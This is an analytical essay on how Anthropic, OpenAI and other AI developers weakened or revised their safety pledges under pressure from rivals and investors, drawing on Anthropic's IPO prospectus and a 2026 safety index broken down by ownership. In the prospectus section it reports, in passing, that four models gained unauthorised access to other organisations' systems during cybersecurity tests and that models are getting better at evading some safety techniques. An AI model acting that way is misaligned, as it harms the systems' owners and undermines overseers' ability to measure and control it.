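| Date | Document | Main changes | Likeliest main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.1 | Added a danger threshold for help with weapons programmes and split the threshold for AI research in two | Technical findings |
| April 2025 | Preparedness Framework 2 | Let OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones; stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk | Rivals |
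| May 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Excluded the most sophisticated insiders from the thieves its security standard must stop | Difficulty of meeting the standard before a release |
| February 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | Dropped the promise to pause alone; added regular risk reports and outside review | Rivals |

Anthropic's March 2025 changes are the easiest to explain. Its researchers had learned more about which abilities were dangerous, so the company described them more precisely. The reason for the May change is less clear. Anthropic made it about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the security standard. The company may have concluded that no developer could reliably stop a skilled employee from stealing a model, but the approaching release may also have influenced the decision.

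In April 2025 OpenAI explicitly named competition as a reason it could relax a safeguard. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the decision, and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. These conditions prevent OpenAI from just copying the least careful developer. But OpenAI's own staff judge whether it has met them, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers object that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety advisers.

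OpenAI gave a different reason for removing persuasion, saying it would handle that risk through its rules for users and for how its models behave. A cloud investor had little apparent reason to ask for this change, since few customers buy computing power because a model is persuasive.

Anthropic's February 2026 revision was the most important of the four. As first published, it committed Anthropic to consider delaying a model if the company was leading the AI race and thought the risk of a catastrophe was significant. A developer in second place could therefore continue developing a model even if it was seriously worried about a catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping the company's model training while competitors were "blazing ahead" wouldn't help anyone.

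Anthropic gave three other reasons. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had not introduced the rules it had hoped its promise would encourage, and a single company probably couldn't meet some of the strictest security requirements. These reasons are plausible, but uncertain test results could also be a reason to wait. Such results better explain why Anthropic wanted a different kind of threshold than why it gave up the pause.

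Government pressure is a weaker explanation, although Anthropic published the new policy on 24 February, the day Hegseth gave Amodei the ultimatum. Hegseth was demanding fewer limits on how the military used Claude. The scaling policy didn't cover those limits, and Anthropic rejected the demand two days later.

Critics think money was more important. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that Anthropic had a binding commitment when investors valued it at $183 billion and no longer had it when they valued it at $380 billion. Investors lose more from a pause when the company is worth more, so the timing is consistent with the critics' view. However, Anthropic had announced the funding round at $380 billion twelve days before it dropped the promise. Nobody outside the negotiations knows whether the investors who provided the $30 billion had accepted the promise or whether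 Anthropic had already told some of them it would drop it.

The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the four companies now make their promises depend on what competitors do. Google owns all of DeepMind, and no outside cloud company holds a large strategic stake in Meta. A strategic minority investor therefore can't have caused the change at either company, so pressure from rivals is the simplest explanation for all four. Investors may still have added to that pressure at Anthropic and OpenAI by paying for them to compete on such a large scale.

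Government inaction probably made the problem worse. The companies weakened their voluntary promises before governments had created a lasting alternative, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A law requiring every developer to pause under the same conditions would remove much of the competitive reason not to pause.

### How a promise comes to depend on rivals

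Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessments and plans for a model are adequate. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes an exception in which the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. It applies when Anthropic wants to proceed mainly because its own systems add relatively little to the risk that other companies' AI already creates.

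This gives people without a financial stake a say in the decisions where competition is most likely to distort the company's judgement. But the underlying argument can be true for every developer and still lead to a bad result. Suppose five developers each create a 1% chance of a catastrophe. Any one of them can correctly say that stopping alone would leave a risk of nearly 4%. If all five continue for that reason, the total risk stays at nearly 5%.

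If Google released a more dangerous Gemini model, Anthropic could cite it to strengthen the case for releasing a dangerous Claude model, even if nobody at Google had discussed the matter with Anthropic. The same would be true if Google owned no Anthropic shares. But it means that an investor that also competes with a developer can influence the developer's caution without using its shareholder rights.

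### What Anthropic told its shareholders

In its prospectus, Anthropic described its directors' duty to balance profit against the company's public purpose. It did not promise shareholders that safety would always come before profit. The duty allows directors to accept a loss to make a model safer, but the law doesn't specify how large a loss they should accept.

ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes experts who think this leaves the company a lot of freedom. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. Public benefit is much harder to measure than profit, so a director could sincerely defend either a delay or a quick release as good for humanity.

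Anthropic warned shareholders that its safety assessments might lead it to delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. Sharma adds that a team must examine each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers. Shareholders who later complained about a delay would have trouble claiming they had not been warned.

The company was equally open about the pressure in the other direction. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the company admitted it needs to develop the best frontier models to succeed, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It also told shareholders that its models were getting better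 at evading some safety techniques, which could make it harder to measure whether they behave as intended.

Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down alone. In September 2026 Anthropic had proposed that developers pace the release of more capable models. It is willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but says the rest of the plan has to apply across the industry. Mowshowitz also thinks that in the prospectus Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, so that it sounds more like a normal company. Anthropic also told shareholders that it would fall behind its rivals unless its models could help build better ones.

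Anthropic's position on pacing fits the February policy. A shareholder who read both would expect Anthropic to support a slowdown that also bound Google and OpenAI, but to continue development without one. Strategic investors have less to fear from a shared slowdown than from a unilateral one, since rivals would not take customers from the developer they funded, although cloud providers might still sell less computing power. *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* (Primack, 2026) mentions the cynical argument that pacing could improve Anthropic's finances by reducing what it spends on computing. The large minimum payments Anthropic owes would limit that saving.

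Anthropic could probably afford a short delay. Sharma suggests that boards ask their finance chiefs to model a 90-day delay before approving a launch. With the cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September, Anthropic could pay an average quarter's commitments several times over even if it sold nothing. A delay would cost it only part of its revenue, because customers could keep using its older models. Its refusal to slow down unilaterally therefore has more to do with falling behind competitors than with running out of money.

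Shareholders would find it hard to make Anthropic's trust enforce the company's mission. Sharma explains that an outside shareholder or group can sue over the terms of the trust agreement only if it has held at least 10% of a certain class of votes for a year. Amazon and Google each own more than 10% of the company, but their shares carry no ordinary votes and so presumably don't count, which would prevent them from suing either to weaken the trust or to make it stricter.

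Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its public positions could lead to investigations, worse treatment in government contracts or stricter enforcement than its rivals faced. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company still expects to keep speaking out on AI policy. The warnings did not deter buyers, and three weeks after publishing them, Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each. Investors may have accepted that Anthropic's principles could cost them money, or doubted that the company would ever act on those principles in a way that hurt the share price.

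### Safety ratings by ownership

If strategic investors had a large effect on developers' caution, it might show up in independent ratings. The Future of Life Institute published the latest edition of its index in July 2026. Seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. They used public documents and the companies' survey answers, collected up to 3 June.

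The table groups the nine by ownership. The numerical scores come from eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

| Ownership | Developer | Place | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic minority investors | Anthropic | 1st | C+ (2.66) |
| | OpenAI | 2nd | C (2.28) |
| | Z.ai | 5th or 6th | Above F |
| | Mistral | 9th | F |
| Platform-owned | Google DeepMind | 3rd | C (2.01) |
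| | Alibaba Cloud | 5th or 6th | Above F |
| Founder-controlled | Meta | 4th | Above F |
| | xAI | 7th | F |
| | DeepSeek | 8th | F |

Some of these labels are debatable. Meta is both a platform company and founder-controlled, since Mark Zuckerberg holds most of its votes. SpaceX owns xAI, but Elon Musk controls both. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, has taken money from Alibaba and Tencent, and its shares trade in Hong Kong.

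Four of the nine ranked developers had strategic minority investors, and those four included the top two and the bottom one. If the order were random, a group of four would take the top two places one time in six, so the ranking does not show that such investors make a developer safer.

The averages are no more helpful. Anthropic and OpenAI average 2.47, which is 0.46 above Google DeepMind, but the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is almost as large, at 0.38. Adding Mistral would reverse the result, because even a score of 0.7, the value of a D−, would bring the average down to 1.88, below Google DeepMind. Whether strategic investment looked good or bad for safety would then depend on whether one small French company was included.

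Country matters too, since the three Chinese developers work under different laws and publish less about their safety practices. Excluding them and Mistral makes the comparison fairer but leaves only five companies, all American. Google DeepMind would then be the only one in the platform-owned group, so any effect of Google's ownership could not be separated from everything else about Google.

The two leaders also differed from the others before any cloud company bought a stake. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a public mission, four years before Microsoft invested, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company focused on safety. Their high scores could easily be a selection effect, in which strategic investors chose very capable developers whose founders happened to be worried about AI.

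Following the same company over time avoids some of these problems. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, and SpaceX bought it in February 2026. But Musk ran xAI before and after the purchase. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the same period without changing owners, so a company can move two or three places for reasons other than a change of owner. The reviewers attributed Meta's rise partly to a more detailed safety framework, and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

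The ratings mostly measure what developers publish and promise, and eWEEK cautions that the ratings don't certify how safely any model performs. No company scored above C− for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. Anthropic came first overall, even though the reviewers told it to reverse its February retreat from its promise to pause, the commitment that would have cost its investors the most.
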